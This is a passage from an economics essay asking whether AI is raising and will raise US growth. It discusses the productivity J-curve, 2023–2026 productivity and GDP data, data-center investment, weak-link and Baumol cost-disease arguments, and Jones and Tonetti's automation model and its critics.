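Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) find that counting the hidden investment around computers and software would put the level of American TFP 15.9 percent above the official figure at the end of 2017. An earlier draft, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), puts the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. Correcting for the widening between those dates would add about 0.3 points a year to growth after 2004, but it would remove only a small part of the slowdown from 3 to 1.5 percent. Because the gap was still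 widening, the period of overstated growth had not arrived on balance, decades after firms began buying computers.

The J-curve makes slow measured growth hard to interpret for AI. Syverson writes that growth can be understated for well over a decade, so weak productivity figures could mean either that AI is having no effect or that the figures are missing its effect. Distinguishing between the two would require evidence that firms are spending heavily to reorganize and, eventually, higher measured output.

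### Will AI take as long?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect AI to follow the older pattern. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that its economic effects will take decades. Their "normal" technologies include major ones such as electricity and the internet. Their argument rests on the difference between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. Research can move quickly while organizations, professional rules and laws change at their usual speed.

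They also argue that test results are a poor guide to usefulness. An AI system may pass a bar exam, but lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions. In medicine, a widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, then missed about two thirds of cases when hospitals used it. Failures like that give hospitals good reason to adopt AI slowly. The argument is weaker for work such as programming, where people can check results quickly and undo most mistakes easily.

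There are two main reasons to expect AI to spread faster than electricity. First, most offices can use AI through computers and internet connections they already have, whereas electrification required power stations, cables and eventually new factories. AI companies need data centers, but their customers do not have to build them. Second, an improved model can reach every customer at once. Syverson describes AI adoption over the past couple of years as rapid. Still, giving an employee an AI program on a laptop is roughly like attaching an electric motor to a factory's old drive shaft, and most of the gain from electricity in the 1920s came from redesigning the factory.

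The other reason is that AI, unlike an electric motor, might do part of the redesign itself. An AI system can write software that connects it to a company's records, document procedures and help train staff. In the example above, if AI did half of the reorganization at little cost, the firm would need five employees for it instead of ten, and sales would fall by 5 percent instead of 10. Alternatively, ten employees could finish in one year. New companies could also organize around AI from the start, as firms did with new plants in the 1920s, without waiting for old buildings to wear out.

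Managers would still have to choose which decisions to hand over to AI and who is responsible for mistakes, and regulators would have to approve some of the changes. The University of Sussex's *AI's emergence does not guarantee a raw deal for workers*, which summarizes later research by Crafts, gives three causes of past delays: gradual improvement of the technology, slowly falling equipment prices and slow organizational change. Rapid progress in AI could shorten the first two delays even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organizations change slowly.

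The delays seem to have become shorter, at about 80 years for steam, 40 for electricity and 25 for computers if counted from the microprocessor. But the trend depends on the starting dates. ITIF counts computers from the first integrated circuit, which it dates to 1957, making their delay nearly 40 years, about as long as electricity's. Counting steam from Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712 would add more than half a century to its delay. Three cases with such flexible starting dates cannot give a reliable estimate of the delay for AI.

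Syverson concludes that past booms of this kind raised productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two. Crafts's estimates for steam are lower. If AI is a similar kind of tool, a sensible first guess is that it will provide a similar boost after some delay. That would raise growth from 2 percent to perhaps 3 or 3.5 percent for a time, or keep it near 2 percent if older sources of growth are fading.

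That guess depends on people remaining necessary for most work. Steam engines replaced waterwheels, electric motors replaced shafts and belts, and computers took over calculation and record-keeping. Each eliminated some jobs, but workers could move to the many tasks that the machines could not do. Garfinkel (2023), in *The impact of artificial intelligence*, argues that if AI eventually replaces workers in most fields, the closest comparisons are the Industrial Revolution as a whole and the Neolithic Revolution, when people first took up farming.

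## Has AI raised economic growth so far?

In early 2023, the best AI systems could reliably do little more than short tasks. By 2026, some were completing work that takes a skilled person many hours. American economic growth has stayed close to its usual rate throughout. The table compares US real GDP growth with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the research organization Epoch AI calculates from the results of many tests.

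| Year | A leading model | Index score | Real GDP growth, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 2.9 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 2.8 |
| 2025 | GPT-5 | 150 | 2.1 |
| 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 167 | 2.4 (four quarters to September) |

In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI finds that the best AI score rose about 90 percent faster after April 2024 than before. GDP growth has not sped up in the same way. The growth rates Quartz reports for 2024 and 2025 predate a September 2026 revision by the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which covered every quarter from the start of 2021 to the start of 2026, according to BEA's *Information on 2026 Annual Updates*. If the population grew by half a percent in the four quarters to September 2026, GDP per person rose by about 1.9 percent, the same as its average annual growth since 1870.

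METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by a model's "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. A later estimate for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours, though METR warns that its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In March 2026, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20 percent, a small change compared with the sixtyfold rise from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

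Neither measure translates directly into economic terms, because a point on Epoch's index has no fixed dollar value and METR's tasks are mostly software problems with a clear test of success.

### Productivity and hours worked

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) comparison of the years since late 2019 with 2007–2019 also shows the rise in productivity growth that Syverson describes, from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). GDP growth has still not risen far above 2 percent, because total hours worked have hardly grown. Over the four quarters to September 2026, productivity rose 2.1 percent, according to BLS's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, as business output rose 2.3 percent and hours only 0.2 percent.

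Productivity growth has so far fallen as AI models have improved, whereas one might expect it to rise if better AI were its main cause. The Polish newspaper Parkiet's *W USA zmniejsza się presja inflacyjna związana z płacami* reports that BLS now puts productivity growth at 3.2 percent in 2024 and 2.3 percent in 2025. Using earlier data, Batten calculated in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell* that productivity grew by an average of 2.7 percent a year from the beginning of 2023 to the third quarter of 2025.

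The decline may not mean much, because productivity varies with the business cycle and statisticians keep revising it. BLS calculated the latest figure before BEA revised third-quarter GDP upward. If all the extra output came from businesses, productivity growth over the four quarters would be about 2.4 percent instead of 2.1.

Growth in TFP, which accounts for changes in equipment as well as hours, has sped up too. TFP grew about 0.6 percent a year from 2007 to 2019 and 1.1 percent a year from 2019 to 2024, calculated from an index that BEA (2026) publishes with BLS. It grew 1.6 percent in 2023 and 1.5 percent in 2024. Those rates are high by recent standards but far below the 3 to 5 percent that the strictest definition of transformative AI requires.

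### Spending on data centers

Building data centers and power equipment for AI adds to GDP as soon as companies pay American workers and suppliers, even if the facilities are never used productively, while using AI adds to GDP only when people produce more with it. The effect of construction is easier to see now. In RTTNews' *U.S. Economic Growth Exceeds Estimates In Q3* (2026), Michael Pearce of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics attributes the strong third quarter partly to a "rampant AI boom". He expects growth in 2027 to depend increasingly on investment in AI and defense, and on companies adding to their inventories.

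Headline GDP figures don't list AI separately, so its contribution has to be estimated. Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned to raise their investment from $410 billion in 2025 to about $725 billion in 2026. The $315 billion increase is about 1 percent of US GDP, so it would add roughly one percentage point to growth if all the money went to American producers.

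But much of it pays for chips and servers from abroad, which add nothing to American output. The standard formula shows why:

GDP = consumer spending + investment + government spending + exports − imports

Suppose a company building a data center spends $60 million on servers made in Taiwan and $40 million on American builders and suppliers. Investment rises by $100 million and imports by $60 million, so GDP rises by $40 million. Subtracting imports only removes foreign production that the investment figure already includes, so the imports themselves don't shrink the economy.

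This subtraction was large in the second quarter of 2026. According to Financial Express' *US economy grows 2.2% in Q2, up sharply from earlier 1.5% estimate*, consumer spending contributed 2.5 percentage points to growth, investment about 0.8 and exports about 0.5. These add up to about 3.8 points, but GDP grew only 2.2 percent. Imports account for nearly all of the difference, although they include cars and medicine as well as chips.

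Sales to American consumers and private investors, which unlike GDP include imported goods, have grown faster than GDP. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) reports that these sales, excluding inventories, rose at an annual rate of 5.8 percent in the third quarter. The economist Menzie Chinn calls this measure "core GDP". A boom in data centers that use imported chips would produce such a gap, though falling exports also contributed. *Upward Revision in GDP, "Core GDP"* (Chinn, 2026) cites estimates that growth in both GDP and core GDP will slow to 2.9 percent in the fourth quarter.

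If half of the four companies' additional spending went to imports or to sites abroad, the rest would add about half a percentage point to US growth in 2026, or roughly a fifth of the total. This rough guess includes some spending unrelated to AI, such as Amazon's warehouses, and leaves out other companies that are building data centers.

Investment also adds to growth only while it is rising. If the four companies spent $725 billion again in 2027, output would stay at its higher level, but their spending would add nothing to growth. To add another half point, they would have to spend more than $1 trillion. If they cut back to $500 billion, their spending would reduce growth.

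### Did AI cause the rise in productivity?

In his August 2026 paper for the Economic Innovation Group, Syverson concludes that nobody knows yet whether AI has raised economic growth. Case studies have convinced him that AI raised productivity in particular workplaces, but the national figures are harder to interpret. The timing makes it unlikely, in his view, that AI alone started the acceleration in productivity growth. Another possible cause he identifies is the pandemic-era rise in job changes and new businesses, which began at about the same time.

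Syverson looks for an effect of AI by comparing industries. He multiplies each sector's productivity growth by its share of all hours worked to get its contribution to national productivity growth. He then compares how much that contribution changed from 2007–2019 to 2019–2025 with the sector's AI use in a 2025 Census survey. Information, finance and professional services use AI most, while mining, construction, hotels and restaurants use it least.

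Productivity improved more in sectors that use more AI, but the correlation is weak enough to be due to chance. It is weak largely because of retail, where productivity growth sped up although few firms use AI. Without retail, the correlation is more than twice as strong and much less likely to be due to chance. But Syverson warns against dropping a sector simply because it doesn't fit, and with so few sectors, one exception can change the result.

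Another limitation is that the comparison measures AI use at the end of a period that starts about three years before ChatGPT's release. Software companies and banks may have sped up for reasons unrelated to AI, such as the move to remote work, and then adopted AI early because they already relied on computers. A stronger test would compare similar firms that adopted AI at different times.

Labor market data also don't show clearly whether AI has raised growth. Labor's share of business output fell to 53.0 percent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to BLS data in The Tribune. Automation could cause such a fall, but the share was declining long before generative AI. Syverson finds that studies so far show remarkably little effect of AI on employment in either direction.

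### From faster coding to higher output

Programming is a good place to look for early gains because programmers adopted AI quickly and their work leaves detailed records. A 2026 study by He and colleagues found that the amount of merged code (changes accepted into a shared code base) roughly doubled at one firm.

An increase in coding does not necessarily bring a proportional increase in finished software. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by as much as 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, and downloads did not rise correspondingly (*AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, MIT Sloan, 2026).

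The first two numbers could both be right if coding is only part of the work. Suppose a release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go to writing code and 64 to deciding what to build, testing it and fixing it. If AI makes the coding 2.8 times as fast, those 36 hours shrink to 13. The release now takes 77 hours, so the same team can produce 30 percent more releases. Even if coding took no time, output would rise by only 56 percent unless the other work also sped up. The real split between coding and other work may be different, because more coding activity can also mean more abandoned projects.

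The lack of a rise in downloads needs another explanation. Some of the additional programs may appeal to few people, or users may not have found them yet. Downloads also measure economic value imperfectly, since a company can save a lot of money with a program that only its own staff use.

Outside programming, much of the evidence comes from asking people how much time AI saves them. ITIF cites research by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis in which users of generative AI reported saving about 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week, or 5.5 percent of their time. If 40 percent of all workers saved that much and used the time to produce more, output per hour would rise by a little over 2 percent. Spread over three years, that gain could account for the whole rise in productivity growth from 1.5 to 2.2 percent a year.

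So AI could plausibly have an effect of the right size, but the calculation assumes that workers turn all the time they save into extra output. A worker who finishes a report half an hour early may take a longer break or polish the report further. ITIF argues that replacing a worker raises productivity more than giving the worker an AI assistant, because the replaced worker can produce something else in another job. Half an hour saved by each of many employees is harder to use.

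Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper. About 70 percent of the firms used AI, but more than 80 percent reported no effect on productivity or employment over the previous three years. The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three years, which is less than 0.5 percent a year.

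*The state of AI in 2026* (McKinsey, 2026) finds a similar gap between use and results. Among companies with more than $1 billion in revenue, 40 percent were expanding their use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. That share is a crude measure of productivity, because competition can lead firms to pass the gains on to customers, leaving profits unchanged. The gains could also be growing within the 37 percent of firms that already had some.

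Estimates of how many firms use AI vary widely by survey. *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026) cites Census figures in which the share of American firms using AI rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. The Census counts a small shop and a large corporation equally, which probably explains much of the difference from the 70 percent in the executive survey. At the Census pace, half of American firms would use AI in about five more years. That would be fast compared with the adoption of electricity, but a firm can count as an AI user without having reorganized anything.

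### AI revenue and GDP

Customers pay a lot for AI, which is some evidence that they find it useful. Axios (2026), citing unnamed sources, reports that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue is nearly $70 billion. Reuters (2026), citing one source, reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue was more than $65 billion in July. Both figures are unaudited, and they show what each company would earn in a year if its recent sales continued.

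Together they total about $135 billion, or 0.4 percent of a US GDP of around $32 trillion. Some of the customers are abroad, and revenue is not the same as a contribution to GDP. If a law firm pays $1 million for AI and still sells the same legal services at the same price, the AI company's measured output rises but the law firm's falls, because statisticians subtract what a firm buys from other firms. GDP rises only if the law firm also produces more or saves on something else.

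In the second quarter of 2026, the total output of private service industries grew at an annual rate of 6.0 percent before subtracting purchases from other firms and 2.5 percent after, according to BEA's *GDP (Third Estimate), Industries, Corporate Profits, State GDP, and State Personal Income* (2026). Service firms were therefore buying much more from other firms, but the totals don't show how much of it was AI.

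AI revenue is still too small to move GDP much. But if the two companies' revenue doubled every year, it would reach about 3.4 percent of today's GDP after three years. The increase in the third year would be 1.7 percent of GDP, which would be easy to see in the national accounts unless customers cut other spending to pay for it.

### Early days or a lasting bottleneck?

AI has clearly not raised American growth by several percentage points yet. It has plausibly added a smaller amount, perhaps half a point from building data centers plus some unknown part of the 0.7-point rise in productivity growth. The evidence cannot yet show whether AI's contribution will become much larger.

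AI's effect on growth so far may be small because firms have only begun to adapt. They may still be learning which work to give to AI, and the cost of reorganizing may be holding down measured productivity, as in the productivity J-curve. Alternatively, AI may be speeding up tasks that were never the main limit on output, in which case even much better models would add little. Either explanation would produce the current pattern of rapid AI progress on tests, large gains in some tasks and small gains for most firms.

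If firms are still at an early stage of using AI, then over the next several years those that adopted it first should pull ahead, more companies should report higher profits or lower prices, and software releases should start catching up with the amount of code. If there is instead a lasting bottleneck, the gap between code and releases should widen as models improve, and companies should spend a growing share of their budgets on work that AI has not sped up, such as testing and approval. Three years of data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

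## What happens to growth while some tasks still need people?

A lasting bottleneck would hold output down however good AI became at everything else. In his slides, Jones uses the iPhone as an example. Apple has to design, manufacture, market and sell the phone, and look after its customers. Suppose each of these steps can handle 100,000 phones a day, and AI then makes design a thousand times faster. Apple still sells 100,000 phones a day, because its factories and shops work no faster. Manufacturing and retail are now weak links, meaning essential tasks that improve slowly and so limit total output. Conversable Economist traces the idea to the economist Michael Kremer, whose 1993 theory was partly a response to the *Challenger* disaster, in which the space shuttle exploded after a rubber seal called an O-ring became brittle in the cold and leaked.

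Most production is more flexible than this. A better design can make a phone easier to assemble, for instance, so extra design work can replace some factory work. The elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace another. If one input becomes 10 percent cheaper relative to the others, firms use about 10 × σ percent more of it relative to the others. At a σ of 0.3 they use only about 3 percent more, so they spend less on it than before. At a σ of 1 their spending on it stays the same, and above 1 it rises.

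When σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is below 1, every task is essential. For example, if a product depends equally on two tasks, σ is 0.5, and both tasks and output start at 100, doubling one task raises output to 133. Increasing that task tenfold raises output to 182, and an infinite amount raises it only to 200. If σ were 1 or more, an infinite amount of one task would make output infinite.

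### Infinite productivity at some tasks

The same reasoning gives a formula for how much the economy would gain if machines became infinitely good at some tasks and no better at the rest. It comes from Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper that Jones wrote with his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Let *Y* be total output, let *Y*₁, *Y*₂ and so on be the output of each task, and let *r* stand for (1 − σ)/σ. Total output then follows

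Y^(−r) = a₁Y₁^(−r) + a₂Y₂^(−r) + …

where the *a*'s are fixed weights. When σ is below 1, *r* is positive, so producing more of a task makes its term smaller. In competitive markets, each term's share of the total equals that task's share of all costs. If machines make tasks with a combined cost share *s* infinitely productive, the terms for those tasks fall to zero, and the right-hand side shrinks to 1 − *s* of its former size. Solving for output gives

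new output / old output = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software is about 2 percent of US GDP. About two thirds of GDP goes to workers, and Jones and Tonetti assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, which makes *s* one third. The table shows how much output would rise in each case.

| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (s = 2 percent) | 0.9 percent | 2 percent | 6 percent |
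| All cognitive work (s = 1/3) | 19 percent | 50 percent | 238 percent |

Jones and Tonetti prefer a σ of 0.3. At that value they report 18 percent for cognitive work, but their formula gives 19. The choice of σ greatly affects the result for cognitive work and has very little effect on the result for software. Conversable Economist reports another version of the calculation from Jones's essay, in which AI replaces half of all inputs and GDP rises by 19 percent. That result fits a σ of 0.2, while a σ of 0.3 would give a rise of 35 percent.

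Large gains come only when machines can do nearly everything. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.3, making machines infinitely productive at tasks that account for 90 percent of costs multiplies output by 2.7. The multiple is 3.6 at 95 percent and 7.2 at 99 percent. Jones concludes that machines have to take over the vast majority of weak links before growth speeds up much.

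A gain of 19 percent is small compared with what people usually expect from a country of geniuses in a data center. Because it is a one-time gain, its effect on annual growth depends on how quickly it arrives. Over ten years, it would add about 1.7 percentage points a year to growth, far more than the 0.1 points or less that Daron Acemoglu expects. Over thirty years, it would add about 0.6 points a year.

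The formula also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, although people who used to do cognitive work could move to those tasks. If they all did so and worked as well as the people already there, the labor in the remaining jobs would double. At a σ of 0.3, total output would then rise by about 48 percent instead of 19. Over ten years, that would add 4 percentage points to annual growth, enough to refute the 2 percent forecast. This figure is optimistic, since few accountants could quickly become electricians. But weak links alone don't guarantee 2 percent growth during a fast transition, even at the low σ that Jones and Tonetti prefer.

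### Baumol's cost disease

When machines improve some tasks and not others, the tasks that haven't improved become relatively more expensive and take up a larger share of spending. This is called Baumol's cost disease, after the economist William Baumol.

Suppose a factory worker sews 10 shirts a day, a nurse looks after 5 patients, and each earns $200. Leaving other costs aside, a shirt costs $20 and a day of care costs $40. New machines then let the factory worker sew 100 shirts a day, and competition for workers doubles everyone's pay to $400. A shirt now costs $4. A day of care costs $80, even though nurses work as they did before, because a hospital that paid less would lose its nurses to the factory. Nobody is worse off, since a nurse's daily pay still buys care for 5 patients and now buys 100 shirts instead of 10.

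Total growth slows, however, because it is an average of growth in each part of the economy, weighted by spending. Suppose productivity rises 10 percent a year in one half of the economy and 1 percent a year in the other. Overall productivity growth starts at 5.5 percent. With σ at 0.3, people spend a falling share of their income on the products that are getting cheaper, and after about 35 years that share is down to 10 percent. Overall growth is then 1.9 percent, although neither half has slowed.

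Computers have followed this pattern. Jones and Tonetti calculate that the share of American business income earned by computers and related equipment rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0 percent. Computing power grew enormously over the same years, but its price fell even faster. Jones points out that people now have 100 million times as many transistors in a desktop computer as they had in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can then invert it almost instantly.

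The same thing can happen inside a single job. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because machines would soon read scans better than they could. Jones notes that there are now more radiologists and that their pay has risen. Reading scans is only one of their tasks, and when it becomes cheaper, the others become more valuable. Jones thinks that automating 75 percent of a job's tasks can raise its wages, but that automating all of them lowers wages, as he expects will happen to Uber drivers.

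### Why automation has kept growth going

Cost disease should have slowed American growth long ago if machines had kept doing the same tasks. Jones and Tonetti argue that growth continued because machines kept taking over new tasks, and they try to measure how much this contributed to growth.

In the model, either a machine or a person can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Suppose a worker does a task for $10, and a machine would cost $15 but gets cheaper every year. The firm switches when the machine's cost reaches $10, so it saves nothing at first. The savings come later because the machine keeps improving, while the worker would not have improved much. If machines improve 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, then twenty years after the switch the machine does the task for about half of what a worker would cost.

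Growth in TFP therefore has two parts:

TFP growth = general improvement + capital share × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

General improvement includes people getting better at given tasks and anything that makes all tasks more productive. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, TFP grew 1.2 percent a year and capital received about 35 percent of income. Jones and Tonetti find that general improvement was at most −0.1 percent a year and that the advantage of machines was at least 3.6 points. (These figures match TFP growth, since 0.35 × 3.6 is about 1.3, and subtracting 0.1 gives 1.2.) The advantage was at least 3 points in every industry they studied, and 9.5 points in computer and electronics manufacturing.

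The measured improvement in people over seventy years is small partly because official TFP figures already subtract the effect of more schooling, and partly because much of what looks like human progress comes from better tools. Jones and Tonetti say a college graduate today is probably not much better at writing essays *without a computer* than a graduate in 1950.

They also estimate what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. TFP growth would have been about 1.0 percentage points a year lower, a reduction of 87 percent. Machines would have become extremely good at the tasks they already did, but cost disease would have made those tasks nearly worthless. Capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero by 2023, compared with an actual share of 42 percent.

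The 87 percent figure depends on the starting date, since a longer freeze leaves more time for the lost growth to build up. Freezing automation in 1987 would have removed about half of TFP growth in retail and software, and 57 percent in car making. The figure also depends on what counts as automation. Switching a task from people to machines adds nothing to growth at the moment of the switch, so if only that moment counts, automation explains none of past growth. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at around half.

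### The loop between automation and ideas

To project future growth, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Output funds research, and the resulting ideas improve machines much faster than they improve people. Better machines take over more tasks, including some in research, so output rises and funds still more research. This resembles the loop that sped up growth before families began having fewer children, except that machines now supply the extra labor. Weak links slow the loop, as does the rising difficulty of finding ideas, for which Jones and Tonetti use the values given earlier (λ = 1 and φ = −2).

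Jones and Tonetti run the model at two speeds. The slower version treats AI as a continuation of past automation and gives machines the 3.6-point advantage found in private business as a whole. In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as they did in the computer industry, with an advantage of 9.5 points. Jones and Tonetti regard these as extremes and expect the real transition to be a mixture.

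History can't show whether machines will eventually do every task, so each version has three possible endings.

| Ending | Past patterns continue | All machines improve like computers |
|---|---|---|
| Machines take over every task by some date | Growth explodes, but not this century | Growth explodes before 2060 |
| The share of tasks that need people shrinks toward zero without reaching it | Growth climbs very slowly toward 19 percent | Growth explodes before 2060 |
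| About 3 percent of tasks always need people | Growth rises, then falls toward 0.5 percent | Growth rises, then falls toward 0.5 percent |

The 0.5 percent in the last row is the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at given tasks. Once machines are almost infinitely good at the other tasks, output can grow further only as people get better at theirs, which is the extreme case of cost disease. In this model, an explosion means income becomes infinite at a particular date. In reality, growth would speed up until something outside the model stopped it.

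If past patterns continue, growth in income per person rises from 2.0 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than under constant growth, or roughly 0.3 percentage points of extra growth a year. The three endings also look the same for the next 75 years, so an economist who saw 2.5 percent growth in 2075 could not tell whether an explosion or near-stagnation was coming.

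In a simulation where all machines improve like computers, growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. American income per person has recently grown about 1.9 percent a year, so the economy is not on this path so far.

The long-run results depend on the strength of the loop, which Jones and Tonetti measure with a number called Φ (a capital phi, unrelated to the φ in the idea equation). In the middle ending, if Φ is below 1, growth eventually settles at

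long-run growth = Φ × population growth / (1 − Φ)

If Φ is above 1, growth explodes. Φ is about 2.06 in the faster version and 0.95 in the slower one. With Φ at 0.95 and population growing 1 percent a year, the formula gives long-run growth of 19 percent a year. That would fall to 9 percent if Φ were 0.90, and growth would have no limit if Φ were 1.0. If Φ stayed at 0.95 but population grew half a percent a year, as assumed earlier for the United States, long-run growth would be 9.5 percent. The distant future in this model is therefore extremely uncertain, even in the version that extends past trends. The slow start is less sensitive to the exact value of Φ, because growth accelerates gradually when Φ is slightly above or below 1.

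### How reliable are the estimates?

The estimates have changed with each version of the work. In the January 2026 draft, Jones and Tonetti put the advantage of machines at 5 points or more and found that output would be 4 percent higher by 2040 and 19 percent higher by 2060. The March draft, the source of the figures above, lowered the advantage to 3 points and the 2060 gain to 13 percent. The slides Jones presented in May show somewhat faster growth. For the faster version, the three growth rates marked on the chart are 4.7, 7.3 and 13.0 percent, compared with 4.2, 6.1 and 9.6 percent in March. For the slower version, the rates are only about 0.1 points higher than in March.

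A more serious problem is how Jones and Tonetti measured automation. No statistical agency records which tasks machines do, so they asked ChatGPT. For car making, they told it to list 100 essential tasks that existed both in 1950 and today, such as engine assembly and windshield installation. It then estimated how automated each task was at ten-year intervals. For private business as a whole, the automated share rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023, so machines took over about 1.7 percent of the remaining human tasks each year. In the January draft, Jones and Tonetti call these estimates the key "weak link" in their results.

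If the true rate of automation was half as high, the minimum advantage of machines falls from 3.6 points to 0.1 in private business and becomes negative in software. These are lower limits, so machines could still have had an advantage, but the data would no longer establish it.

An error of that size is easy to imagine. Jones and Tonetti count every task equally, so the result depends on how finely ChatGPT divides up the work. Suppose it lists 100 tasks, and the number that need people falls from 67 to 19. If it had split management and customer service more finely, adding 20 tasks that still need people, the number would have fallen from 87 to 39, and the measured rate of automation would be 1.1 percent a year instead of 1.7. Jones and Tonetti plan to repeat the exercise many times to see how much the answers vary. That would reveal random errors, but not a consistent tendency to divide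 some kinds of work more finely than others.

They also assume the value of σ, based mostly on studies of how easily firms substitute equipment for workers. One review of these studies argues for an average of 0.3, while more recent studies find values from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat such estimates as upper limits, because firms that replace workers are partly changing *who* does a task, and σ describes only how well one task makes up for another. Freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 57 percent of TFP growth if σ were 0.1, and 134 percent if it were 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. The conclusion that past automation was important therefore depends much less on σ than on the ChatGPT estimates.

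Forecasts are more sensitive to σ. By a rough formula in the March draft, raising it from 0.3 to 0.5 would lift Φ in the slower version from about 1 to 1.3, so growth would eventually explode. The studies also measure how firms respond to ordinary changes in wages and equipment prices, and nobody has observed what people do when a third of all work becomes free. They might find ways around the remaining bottlenecks that weren't worthwhile before, such as designing houses that need fewer electricians. But the easiest substitutions may come first. *AI and Scale* (2026), a study of AI that interprets images, projects that the elasticity between AI and human labor will fall from above 1 to below 1 as the technology spreads. That elasticity is different from σ, but its projected fall suggests that a fixed σ may describe a long transition poorly.

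### What the critics dispute

The data scientist Dominic Coey objects that little in the model is specific to AI. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a response to the January draft, he points out that ideas in the model improve all machines at once, whereas in reality inventors would concentrate on a task that held back the whole economy because automating it would be very profitable. Jones and Tonetti could answer that this has always been true. They assume that firms tend to automate the most expensive human tasks first, yet they estimate that machines took over less than 2 percent of the remaining tasks a year.

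Coey also suggests adding digital workers, AI systems that companies can multiply by investing in them. This would change less than it seems to, because a digital worker is a kind of capital, and the model already allows capital to do any task it is good enough at. Even ten million copies of an AI programmer can't do a task that requires hands. But if digital workers could do the bottleneck tasks, the shortage of human labor would no longer limit growth.

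He also suggests that AI might help the people who do the bottleneck tasks. A nurse might look after more patients if an AI system wrote notes and watched monitors. In the model, machines and people never share a task, so Jones and Tonetti would have to divide nursing into smaller tasks and count note-taking as automated. They do something similar when they measure partly automated work. The gain then appears in the model, but only if the tasks are divided finely enough.

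Coey's most damaging point may be that AI could change the idea equation. If AI helps scientists find and combine earlier discoveries, φ would be higher than in the past. The effect could be large, because Φ is proportional to λ / (1 − φ). Raising φ from −2 to −1 increases that ratio from one third to one half. In the slower version, this raises Φ from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth explodes instead of settling at a high rate. Coey has only anecdotes that AI is having this effect, though, and he acknowledges that suggesting extensions is much easier than building a better model.

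In *Weak links and limits to economic growth*, a July 2026 blog post, Bayesian Investor accepts most of Jones and Tonetti's model but expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in their fastest scenario. Jones and Tonetti assume a fixed list of tasks and project future automation from the speed at which specialized machines took over those tasks. Bayesian Investor argues that this speed is irrelevant to AI that can learn almost any task. A combine harvester had no effect on typing, but a system whose skills transfer between tasks could take over many kinds of work in a few years. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, mostly before such systems were in wide use.

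The fixed list of tasks is easier to defend than the speed. Jones and Tonetti treat the many kinds of work that did not exist in 1950 as new ways of doing old tasks, as a tractor guided by satellite is a new way of tilling soil. They add that if every task is essential, inventing more of them could easily reduce output, because each is another possible weak link. They also tried a version in which new products require new tasks, and say it gives many of the same predictions. A longer list would not help growth anyway unless machines could do the additional tasks.

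The two sides still disagree widely about the speed of automation. Jones and Tonetti think people will be doing some tasks for at least several more decades, such as caring for a patient with dementia through a confused night or rewiring an old building. The blog post predicts that AI will outperform people by about 2030 at any of these tasks that growth requires, because robots will then be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. Cutting the share of tasks that need people from 19 percent in 2023 to 1 percent by 2030 would mean automating about a third of the remaining tasks every year. In the computer industry, the fastest in Jones and Tonetti's data, the rate was about 4 percent a year.

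The blog post's evidence for such a jump is rapid progress on cognitive tests and demonstrations of robots that have learned to use their hands. It offers no measurements of robots replacing workers at anything like this pace. Jones answers with the example of self-driving cars. In 2005 a self-driving car won a desert race organized by DARPA, the US military's research agency, and more than twenty years later people still do most of the driving. But driving is only one task, and most of those years came before the general-purpose systems that the faster forecast depends on.

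## What happens to growth if machines can do all the work?

If machines could do every task, a shortage of people would no longer hold back the rest of the economy. Today it does, because capital and labor grow in different ways. An economy can invest part of its output in more capital, such as machines, buildings and equipment, which then helps produce still more. Economists call inputs that investment can increase accumulable. Labor is the most important input that isn't accumulable, because higher output has not led to a larger workforce since the demographic transition.

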